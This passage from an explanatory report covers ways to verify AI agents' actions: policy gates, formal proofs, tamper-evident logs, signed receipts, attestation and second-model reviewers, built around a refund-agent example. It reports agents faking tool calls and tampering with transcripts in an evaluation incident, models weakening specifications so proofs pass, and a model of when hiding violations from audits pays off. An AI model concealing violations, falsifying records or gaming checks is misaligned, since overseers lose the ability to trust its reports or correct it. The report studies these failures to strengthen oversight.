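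How precise a rule can be also depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026), which presents a verified policy engine, gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that the agent copied from a list of servers and has not rewritten since. The rule is straightforward when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. With a general command-line tool, many different text commands can copy a file, so a rule can only approximate what its author meant. A company that wants strong rules therefore has a reason to give its agent narrow tools, such as a refund function instead of general access to the payment system.

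*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested gates that apply small rules to tool arguments and database state. It found that they can increase task success as well as safety, although people usually expect a gated agent to complete fewer tasks. The benchmark's tools accept calls that break the policy, and the score depends on the final state of the database. A forbidden change can therefore make a task fail without producing an error. If a gate blocks the change, the agent can still finish correctly.

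Whether this happens in a particular company depends on how many tasks the gate rescues and how many it wrongly stops. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and proposes a forbidden call in 60 of them. The gate blocks all 60, and the agent finds a permitted way to finish 40 of those tasks. If the gate wrongly stops 2% of the other 940 tasks, all of which would have succeeded, the company loses about 19 tasks, for a net gain of about 21. If it wrongly stops 5%, the company loses 47, for a net loss of seven. This count leaves out what the customer loses from each stop, such as the rental deposit in Bhatia and Neuman's example.

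### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof shows, in steps that software can check, that every run of a program meets a given specification.

For example, the specification for the daily limit is that the refunds allowed in one day never total more than $2,000. Let Tₙ be the total after n proposed calls.

- At the start of the day, T₀ = 0, which is within the limit.
- Suppose Tₙ ≤ 2,000 and the agent proposes a refund of amount a. If the gate blocks the call, the total stays the same. If the gate allows it, the third rule guarantees that Tₙ + a ≤ 2,000, so the new total is also within the limit.

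The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of calls. This does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the agent is confused, under an attacker's control or deliberately trying to overspend.

Engineers write such proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if one does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because if a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports an extreme case from mathematics, in which Claude's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean and six checkers have accepted it. Readers do not have to trust the author of such a proof, but they do have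 to trust the checker, the specification and the assumptions behind the proof.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

This kind of proof used to be too expensive for most software. The standard comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code.

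Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzz tests find many bugs but cannot come close to trying every input. At a million inputs a second, a fuzz test would need 38 billion years to try all of the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs.

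The project turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a property for Claude to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. It also says Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library.

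These proofs cover only 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call into the libraries, and not every way of using a library. They describe a program with a single thread and a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They establish only that the program does not fail in the listed ways, so a library that calculates a wrong total without crashing would pass.

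The comparison with seL4 therefore slightly flatters the new work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that the seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. The comparison also sets a few weeks of calendar time against 20 person-years of labour, and calendar time leaves out the computing and the number of people. Even so, a few weeks for 123 existing libraries is a very large change, and other groups have since proved more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

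### The case for guarantees

A guarantee is most useful against a fraudster who can keep trying. A monitor that misses one attack in a thousand would let about ten through in 10,000 attempts. More attempts don't help the fraudster exceed the daily limit, because the proof covers every sequence of calls. The guarantee also holds just as well when the company switches to a more capable model.

Proofs also reduce how much people have to read. The Signal project produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. Reviewing those 26,000 lines is still a serious job, but they are only about 1/250 the length of the proof. Reviewers can also focus on whether the specification is the right one, which is the one thing a proof checker cannot confirm.

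Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues on economic grounds that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Galois works in formal methods and has an interest in this conclusion, but the falling cost of proofs supports it. If a company can state a rule exactly, it has little reason to rely on a model to follow it. For an agent, the best place to start with proofs is probably the gate and the payment code behind it, because both are small, both change less often than the model, and a mistake in either affects every refund.

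### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The refund policy above lets an agent refund all $480 of charge 102 without a supervisor by splitting it into two payments of $240, each below the $250 threshold. Engineers could correctly prove that the gate implements this policy, and the agent could still do this. Comparing the total refunded on the charge with $250 would fix the problem, but somebody has to think of it before a proof can help. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule-based gate, also notes that a policy that gives the same verdict every time may still be wrong or incomplete.

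This gap between specification and intention widens when AI writes the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of small coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% contained such a statement and tied it to a separately written specification. The 1.9% is a harsh measure, because a statement can be useful without a separate specification, and the system's prompt did not ask for one. The 94.7% is stronger evidence that a verified program may not be correct.

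Requiring every program to be tied to a specification helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that accepts only programs with this tie, yet 11.48% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from faulty tests or from translation into another programming language. Others could come from specifications that are too weak. In an example they give, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification asks only for a number that is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

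A model can also weaken a statement until it becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model wrote the step in Lean but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. They note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to do this. They also cite a system for which 89.5% of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Novaknown reports a similar problem at OpenAI in October 2026, when about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

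The best defence seems to be testing the specification itself. Vempaty and colleagues recommend running a specification on results known to be wrong to confirm that it rejects them. For the refund policy, a company could keep a list of call sequences that the gate must block, including the two payments of $240, and have someone other than the policy's author add to it. *ToolGuardian* recommends independently written scenarios of this kind, along with mutation tests, which introduce small deliberate errors into the rules to check whether the tests detect them. None of this shows that the list is complete, and one faulty specification can cause errors in several checks at once.

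### When the model of the world is wrong

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a program and its surroundings. The proof of the daily limit assumes that every refund goes through the gate. If a second agent or an old staff tool has the same payment credential, the company can refund $3,000 in a day even though the proof is correct.

Descriptions written by AI are a particular risk. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol, it essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

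Working directly on the compiled program removes some of this risk, because the proof does not rely on the compiler being free of bugs (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The proof still needs a description of the processor and operating system, and OpenNET lists threads, dynamically linked code and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks that the 123-library proofs leave open. A technical post from the Ethereum Foundation also describes gaps that researchers discovered after parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly, had been formally verified.

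Engineers can measure some of the difference between a formal description and the real program by running both on the same inputs. In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through the interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This comparison is a statistical check on the proof's assumptions, so even a strong guarantee relies partly on testing.

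### What a gate settles about the refund

A gate can come closer to settling whether an action was authorised than to settling any other claim about it. If the rules are right, the approvals are genuine and the payment tool can be reached only through the gate, then any refund the gate allows is authorised.

A gate partly protects against side effects. The policy above would block the merge of two customer records because merging is not on its list of permitted calls. It would not block a harmful effect inside a permitted call, such as a database trigger that changes another table. To help check the result, a gate can confirm the amount and the charge, and a proof can show that the payment code calculates correctly, but neither shows that the money reached the customer. A gate's log of its verdicts helps establish a true record, though somebody could alter it. A gate does not show which model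 proposed the call.

Rules help least with open-ended conduct. An instruction such as "treat customers fairly" can't be stated exactly enough to prove. *Sapien* allows conditions in ordinary language, but it passes them to a language model to judge, so that part of the policy is only as reliable as the model. Purpose is even harder to cover with rules, because an agent whose goal is to close tickets can pursue it entirely through permitted calls. A company that suspects this could add a rule that `close_ticket` runs only after the payment provider reports the refund as settled. That would stop the agent from closing refund tickets without paying, but the agent would still have the same goal on every ticket without such a rule.

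## Establishing what ran and what was done: logs, signatures and attestation

A gate's log of its verdicts and the rest of an agent's trace are good evidence only if nobody can change them without being detected. Companies protect these records with hash chains and signatures, and can also collect evidence of which program and model ran. Establishing that nothing is missing from the records is the hardest part.

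### Exposing a later edit

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, called a hash. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the previous hash joined to the new record:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". A toy function, simple enough to work by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the charge number and the amount, and keeps the last three digits.

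| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge 102, $480 | 7 × 0 + 102 + 480 = 582 | 582 |
| 2 | Charge 207, $90 | 7 × 582 + 207 + 90 = 4,371 | 371 |
| 3 | Charge 233, $150 | 7 × 371 + 233 + 150 = 2,980 | 980 |

Suppose someone later changes the second refund to $50. Recalculating that entry's hash gives 331, which doesn't match the stored 371. If they replace 371 with 331, the third entry fails instead, because its hash should now be 700. If they replace that hash too, the log is consistent again, and the company can expose the change only if somebody else kept a copy of the old final hash, 980, that the person who made the change can't alter.

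The toy function is easy to defeat, since charge 217 with $80 gives the same hash as charge 207 with $90. Cryptographers design real functions, such as SHA-256, to make finding a match like that impractical.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested such a log on 10,000 synthetic entries. The chain alone exposed edits at nine of ten positions. It missed an edit to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. It also missed every fork, in which an operator shows different versions of the log to different people. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 and publishing each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain exposed both, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to hold the copy. For a company's internal audits, storage that nobody can overwrite is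 enough.

A hash-chained log can still let a company delete customers' data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service, kept off the agent's machine, that chains hashes of the log's contents and stores the encrypted contents separately. The chain still verifies after the company erases those contents.

### An entry that nobody wrote

Now suppose the agent also refunds $300 on charge 221, between the second and third entries, and the harness never logs it. The log is the same as if the refund had never happened, so the hashes are still 582, 371 and 980, and the chain verifies.

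*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a sound rule can't decide a claim from records that would be the same whether the claim was true or false. For example, the claim that a supervisor approved every refund could be true one day and false on another because the agent also made an unapproved refund that nobody logged. If the records are the same for both days, any rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both. "True" would be wrong for one day and "false" for the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Signatures and outside copies of the final hash don't help, because the unlogged refund doesn't change them.

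One unapproved refund would therefore disprove the company's claim, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any violation. As Zhao points out, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second record helps. The researchers made a coding agent's harness falsify its log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or adding a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the traffic with the model, the programs started and the files changed. Comparing the logs with this ledger exposed all 28 falsifications.

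Logs can have gaps even without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one model. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

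Reading the log more carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against the ledger. One of the best model readers flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. In a test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, checking logs against the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not carry over to a refund agent, but having something to compare the log with would probably still help. Any later check that reads only the harness's log has the same gaps as the log.

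For refunds, the obvious second record is the payment provider's list. The company should look for refunds missing from either the list or the agent's log, because both kinds of mismatch matter equally. If the provider lists four refunds and the log has three, the agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or an employee may have used the same credential. Giving the agent its own credential would rule out the last possibility.

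### Receipts, identities and approvals

A tool receipt is a signed record of one tool call, typically containing the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and the result, and the time. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which the harness runs each call and signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees. Software then compares the agent's report with the receipts, so if the agent reports a refund it never made, there is no receipt to support the claim.

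Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic responses, two-thirds of which contained a deliberate error. NabaOS flagged 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Looking up a receipt number should catch every invented call, so the misses presumably come from errors in matching the agent's prose to its receipts.

The NabaOS signature covers the hashes and the time, but not the extracted counts and facts that the software compares with the agent's report, so those need a signature too. NabaOS also uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. That may be acceptable inside one company, but a customer or regulator needs a public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can make. A receipt signed by the payment provider would be better still, because the harness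 could not have forged it.

An agent's identity is a credential that ties its calls to a particular agent and to the person or company it acts for. As with the refund tool, a valid credential may permit more than the task does. Fortune (2026) describes a shopping agent whose access token allows a purchase even though the user told it to search and not buy. To prevent this, the task's limits have to be attached to the credential, and somebody has to check them before each action.

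Approvals have the same weakness. Zhao gives an invented example in which a user clicks "confirm" in an agent's chat window and the agent emails a document to a press address. The company's authorisation server, which issues permissions, never granted one for that email. A September 2026 draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, says such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". In the refund case, the supervisor's approval should name charge 102 and $480, and a system the agent does not control should record it, so that the agent can't reuse the approval for charge 101.

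A signature is also useless if nobody checks it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated on a message board. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that nineteen of them published keys and sent 429 signed messages in one day. Investigators found that one agent had acted on a signature it had never checked.

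### Which program ran, and which model answered

A company that rents a model sees only its output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing, including using a smaller model, lowering numerical precision, reducing the reasoning budget and returning a stored answer to a similar request.

Hardware attestation lets a company check which program was loaded. When a protected area of a processor starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and produces a report of the hash, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The company compares that hash with the hash of the version it approved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the graphics chips each supply a signed report. Anything loaded after startup, such as new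 instructions for the agent, needs a hash of its own.

Attestation can also narrow the gap left by unlogged actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which tool calls pass, so that an outsider can confirm that it runs the published code and logs what it handles. Actions that bypass the gateway would still be missing from its log. Attestation also still requires trust in the people who set it up. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the evaluation group AVERI tested Google's Gemini without revealing its questions to Google or seeing the model's weights, but Google remained part of the chain of trust.

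A company can check the model's output directly by spot recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of requests on a machine it trusts and comparing the results. It needs the model's weights to do this, and the comparison must allow for small numerical differences between machines.

A cryptographic proof of inference can be checked without access to the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing that model, and then proves that this model produces the stated output from the stated input. Full proofs are very slow to generate. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days.

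*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by having the provider prove only parts of the computation. The provider commits to the whole run before the protocol determines which parts it must prove. If a provider falsified one of 80 parts and had to prove eight chosen at random, the check would catch it 10% of the time. A provider that swapped the whole model would falsify nearly every part, so even a small sample should expose it.

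These proofs may also apply to a converted version of the model. In early experiments for *Seal, Then Sample*, the conversion to whole-number arithmetic was so coarse that a small model produced nonsense. A valid proof of that computation would have provided little evidence about the model the provider advertised.

| Evidence | What the company has to trust | Measured cost | What a valid result means |
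|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside copy | The hash function and whoever holds the copy | Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, against 20.3 for a plain log | Nobody has changed the logged entries since the copy |
| Tool receipt | The harness, its key and the tool | Basu measured under 15 milliseconds per response | The harness recorded this call and this result |
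| Agent identity and approval | The issuer and the safekeeping of keys | Mostly administration: issuing, limiting and revoking credentials | A holder of this credential had this permission |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and the hardware's isolation | Asad and Grunseid measured a 1–3% slowdown when well configured, and 30–40% on standard software | The expected program started on genuine hardware |
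| Spot recomputation | The machine that repeats the run | About one extra run for each request sampled | The stated model gives a closely matching output |
| Full proof of inference | The proof system and the published commitment | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds to make and 2.36 to check, for a model with 7 billion parameters | The committed model produces this output from this input |

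The attestation figures come from a company, Confidential.ai, and measure the slowdown from running inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid didn't time the attestation step or test whether the protection holds against an attacker. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar slowdown of 4–8% on NVIDIA's previous generation of chips. For most companies, attestation with occasional recomputation looks practical now, but full proofs don't. *Towards Verifiable AI* also presents a lighter scheme that commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, but its security depends on an assumption about how models behave, not a standard cryptographic one.

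Receipts, credentials and attestation reports all depend on digital signatures, so one broken signature scheme could make them all forgeable at once. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function that many signatures had relied on. A signature that used SHA-1 on one file would also have been valid for the other.

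### Auditors that read the receipts

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, combines receipts with continuous review. The operator writes down the agent's goals, limits and forbidden actions. A separate service signs a receipt for every tool call and refuses calls that bypass this step. Several small "audit agents" then compare the receipts with the written limits, using fixed rules, a trained classifier and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its goals. If their combined score falls below a threshold, the system can ask the agent to justify itself, block its tools or pause it. The system also signs the agent's justification, but the signature shows only that the agent gave it, and it may be false.

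In 150 test episodes, this design detected violations in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 for simple log monitoring. Removing the receipts added 13.4 seconds to the detection time, and removing the audit agents added 9.8. The receipts allowed a complete reconstruction of events in 85% of episodes, and the checks slowed the agent by less than 6.5%.

These results are weak evidence because the paper is inconsistent. The text gives a 12.4% improvement in detection time, but the times in its table imply about 45%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table. Gupta also doesn't report a miss rate, so the paper doesn't show how many violations the auditors missed. A refund can leave the company in much less than 12 seconds, which is a good reason to keep a gate in front of the payment tool.

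### Why more audits can mean better hiding

So far the agent has been indifferent to the audit. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper published in October by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, model an agent that responds to it. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the evidence, for example by rewriting a command history. In simplified form, the agent's payoff from a violation is:

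gain − cost of hiding − (chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the evidence × penalty)

In an invented example, the penalty for a violation is 100, and an audit always detects an open violation. Hiding a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 15 and reduces the chance that an audit finds the evidence to 20%.

| | 10% of runs audited | 30% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from an open violation | 10 | 30 |
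| Expected loss from a hidden violation | 15 + 2 = 17 | 15 + 6 = 21 |
| Agent that would gain 12 | Violates openly | Obeys |
| Agent that would gain 40 | Violates openly, caught 10% of the time | Hides the violation, caught 6% of the time |

Tripling the audits deters the agent with little to gain. The other agent now finds hiding worthwhile, and the company catches it less often than before. A manager who saw the catch rate fall from 10% to 6% might conclude that the agents had improved.

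A larger penalty can solve this if some evidence always survives. With a penalty of 1,000 and audits of 30% of runs, even a hidden violation loses the agent 15 + 60 = 75, more than the 40 it would gain. Penalties for people are limited by what they can pay, but an AI developer can set a penalty of any size in the agent's training objective. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent in the model, if evidence survives hiding and the agent can't find out in advance which runs will be audited.

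If the agent can erase all the evidence at a loss of 15, however, it loses only 15 by violating, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits, so the agent that gains 40 will always violate. The developer then has to make hiding harder or violations less attractive. If the agent earned 30 for stopping and reporting that it couldn't do the task, it would gain only 10 more by violating, less than the 15 it would lose by hiding the evidence. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which 30% of tasks are impossible. Penalties led to honest work on the solvable tasks but hidden cheating on the impossible ones, until the reward for reporting an impossible task was high enough.

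Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the worst penalty the agents expected was losing credit for the task, so cheating was never worse than stopping. According to the investigation's figures, cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls. The evidence of the main violation still survived.

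The paper is theoretical, and real agents may not weigh penalties as precisely as it assumes. A company that only rents an AI model can't control the model's training objective, but it can control where it keeps its logs. Of the paper's conditions, the survival of evidence is therefore the most useful for such a company to work on.

### A perfect record of a bad refund

In the earlier example of the customer whose bank had already reversed the duplicate charge, the agent refunds the $480 anyway. The approved program is running, the stated model produced the call, the supervisor's approval names the right charge and amount, the provider has signed a receipt, and the log is complete. These records are accurate, but the action they record is harmful because the company has paid the customer twice.

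Such a record can establish who asked for the refund, who approved it and whether the provider received it, and it gives the company a basis for getting the money back. Of the six claims, it best supports "right system" and "true record". It also supports "authority" when each approval is tied to the exact action approved.

Logs, signatures and attestation offer very little evidence of "right purpose". Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because reasoning text varies between models and providers may forbid customers to store it. Similarly, a signed approval doesn't show whether the supervisor understood what they were approving.

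## Having a second model review the work

An accurate record of a bad refund is useful only if someone reads it and notices the mistake. A company that handles thousands of refunds a day can't have people read every record, but it can have a second AI model review them.

A reviewer is a model that looks for mistakes in the work and sends them back to the agent to fix. A monitor looks for actions that may be unauthorised or harmful, and flags or blocks them. With the $480 refund, a reviewer should check whether charge 102 is the duplicate, while a monitor should check whether anyone had allowed the agent to merge two customer records. Reviewers therefore mostly provide evidence about "right result" and monitors about "authority", though either may detect a side effect. A false alarm from a reviewer usually leads to an extra round of work, but a monitor that misses a bad action can let money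 leave the company.

### Asking the agent to check, or asking another model

Agents seldom check their work as they go. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied seven coding models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. After a turn in which it edited files, the agent ran a recognisable check before its next edit only 6.2% to 13.6% of the time, depending on the model.

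The researchers then tested 17 ways of adding checks on about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a similar number from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each task. The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points of tasks solved, and the cost relative to an agent with no added checks.

| When the check happens | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench) |
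|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: instructions tell the agent to test its work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
| During the work: reminders follow edits | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| At the end: a message makes the agent recheck, or rejects the work | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 for designs that reject |
| Before acceptance: a separate model reviews the work | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

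The separate model, which the paper calls a critic, starts with a fresh context. It receives the task and can run its own tests in the agent's workspace, but it is not allowed to change the work. If the critic objects, the agent revises once and the harness accepts the revision without another review. The best review design raised the average score on Terminal-Bench from 55.1% to 64.6%.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contained an IP address. It tested its pattern and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, found that the pattern missed the date, and sent the line back. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed. Without the critic, the same model ran dozens of tests and still failed.

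An agent can damage its own work while checking it. Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a website deployment by publishing test content, left the content in place and failed the task. A refund agent told to "run it and see" might test the payment tool by sending another $480. The refund agent needs a test account, and a critic needs read-only access to the payment system.

Part of the gain from review may come from the second attempt rather than the critic's findings. Some of the designs that act at the end of a run falsely tell the agent that an automated check found the task incomplete. The best of these added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where it came close to the best review design. Review is much cheaper, though, because a critic can approve finished work and identify the fault in the rest. Rejecting every run raised costs by 48% to 76% because every run had to do more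 work.

Adding critics or rounds of review raised the average score slightly. On Terminal-Bench, one critic brought it to 62.7% at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics working separately reached 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds with one critic reached 66.1% at $0.77. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%, so a company should test extra rounds on its own agent before paying for them.

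These results measure accuracy on tasks the agents were trying to solve, so they aren't evidence that a critic would catch an agent that was hiding something. The study also can't show how much the choice of critic matters, because one inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed all seven coding models. Two of the seven were also Qwen models, but their results don't settle whether related models miss the same mistakes. One of them, Qwen3.7-Max, gained more from review than any other model on Terminal-Bench but only about one point on SWE-bench Verified.

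### What to show the reviewer

The four review designs differ in two ways. The critic saw either the agent's changes alone or the changes and the whole trace. It was also instructed either to build a checklist from the task (task-first) or to try to disprove each of the agent's assumptions and claims (claim-guided).

| The critic sees | Approach | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
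| Changes only | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes only | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and whole trace | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Changes and whole trace | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Starting from the task did slightly better in three of the four comparisons, but differences of a point or two are too small to rely on with so few tasks. Showing the critic the whole trace helped on Terminal-Bench, had mixed effects on SWE-bench Verified and raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. On a third set of 18 visual tasks, such as games and data displays, human raters compared reviewed results with those of an unreviewed agent. The net preference for the reviewed results was 21.2 points when critics saw only the changes and 13.2 points when they saw the trace. Most of that gap disappeared when the critics had to look at the rendered result.

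Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default, which seems sensible on cost alone. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* also supports this default, since it found that monitors with less information often did better than those that saw the agent's full sequence of reasoning and tool calls.

For the refund, the reviewer would start with the instruction, the refund policy and the before-and-after comparison of the database. It would look up the customer's payments itself before reading the agent's note that payment 102 is the duplicate. The reason, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), is that an agent reviewing its own work in the same context keeps the same selection of evidence and many of the same blind spots. The paper adds that a reviewer in a separate role may still share the agent's training biases or rely on the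 same misleading document.

### An approval can mean very little

A reviewer that finds some mistakes may still be unable to tell good work from bad. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether models could tell the two apart. They took wrong implementations that ten coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 of these items without knowing who had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests. Overall, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

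| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The first two columns show the reviewer's miss rate (wrong work accepted) and false alarm rate (correct work rejected), and neither is enough to judge a reviewer on its own. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest miss rate of the four, but its results almost exactly match those of a program that rejects 59% of all work at random, which would accept 41% of the wrong work and reject 59% of the correct work. Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong implementations.

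The reviewers ran tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but those tests rarely covered the fault. A reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

Suppose a reviewer with Opus 5.5's rates checks 1,000 refund tasks, of which 50 are wrong. It accepts about 38 of the wrong ones and 876 of the correct ones, so 4.2% of the approved work is wrong, compared with 5% before the review. Refunds may well be easier to review than code, but a company should measure the reviewer's error rates on refunds before it treats approval as evidence that the work is correct.

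These results can be reconciled with the gains on Terminal-Bench because the two studies asked different things of a reviewer. In BOBA, the reviewer had to accept or reject work, including work with mistakes subtle enough to pass the agent's own tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the unaided agents failed 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so the reviewer had more mistakes to find, and an unnecessary objection only gave the agent another chance to check its work. In coding, such objections rarely do harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work correct.

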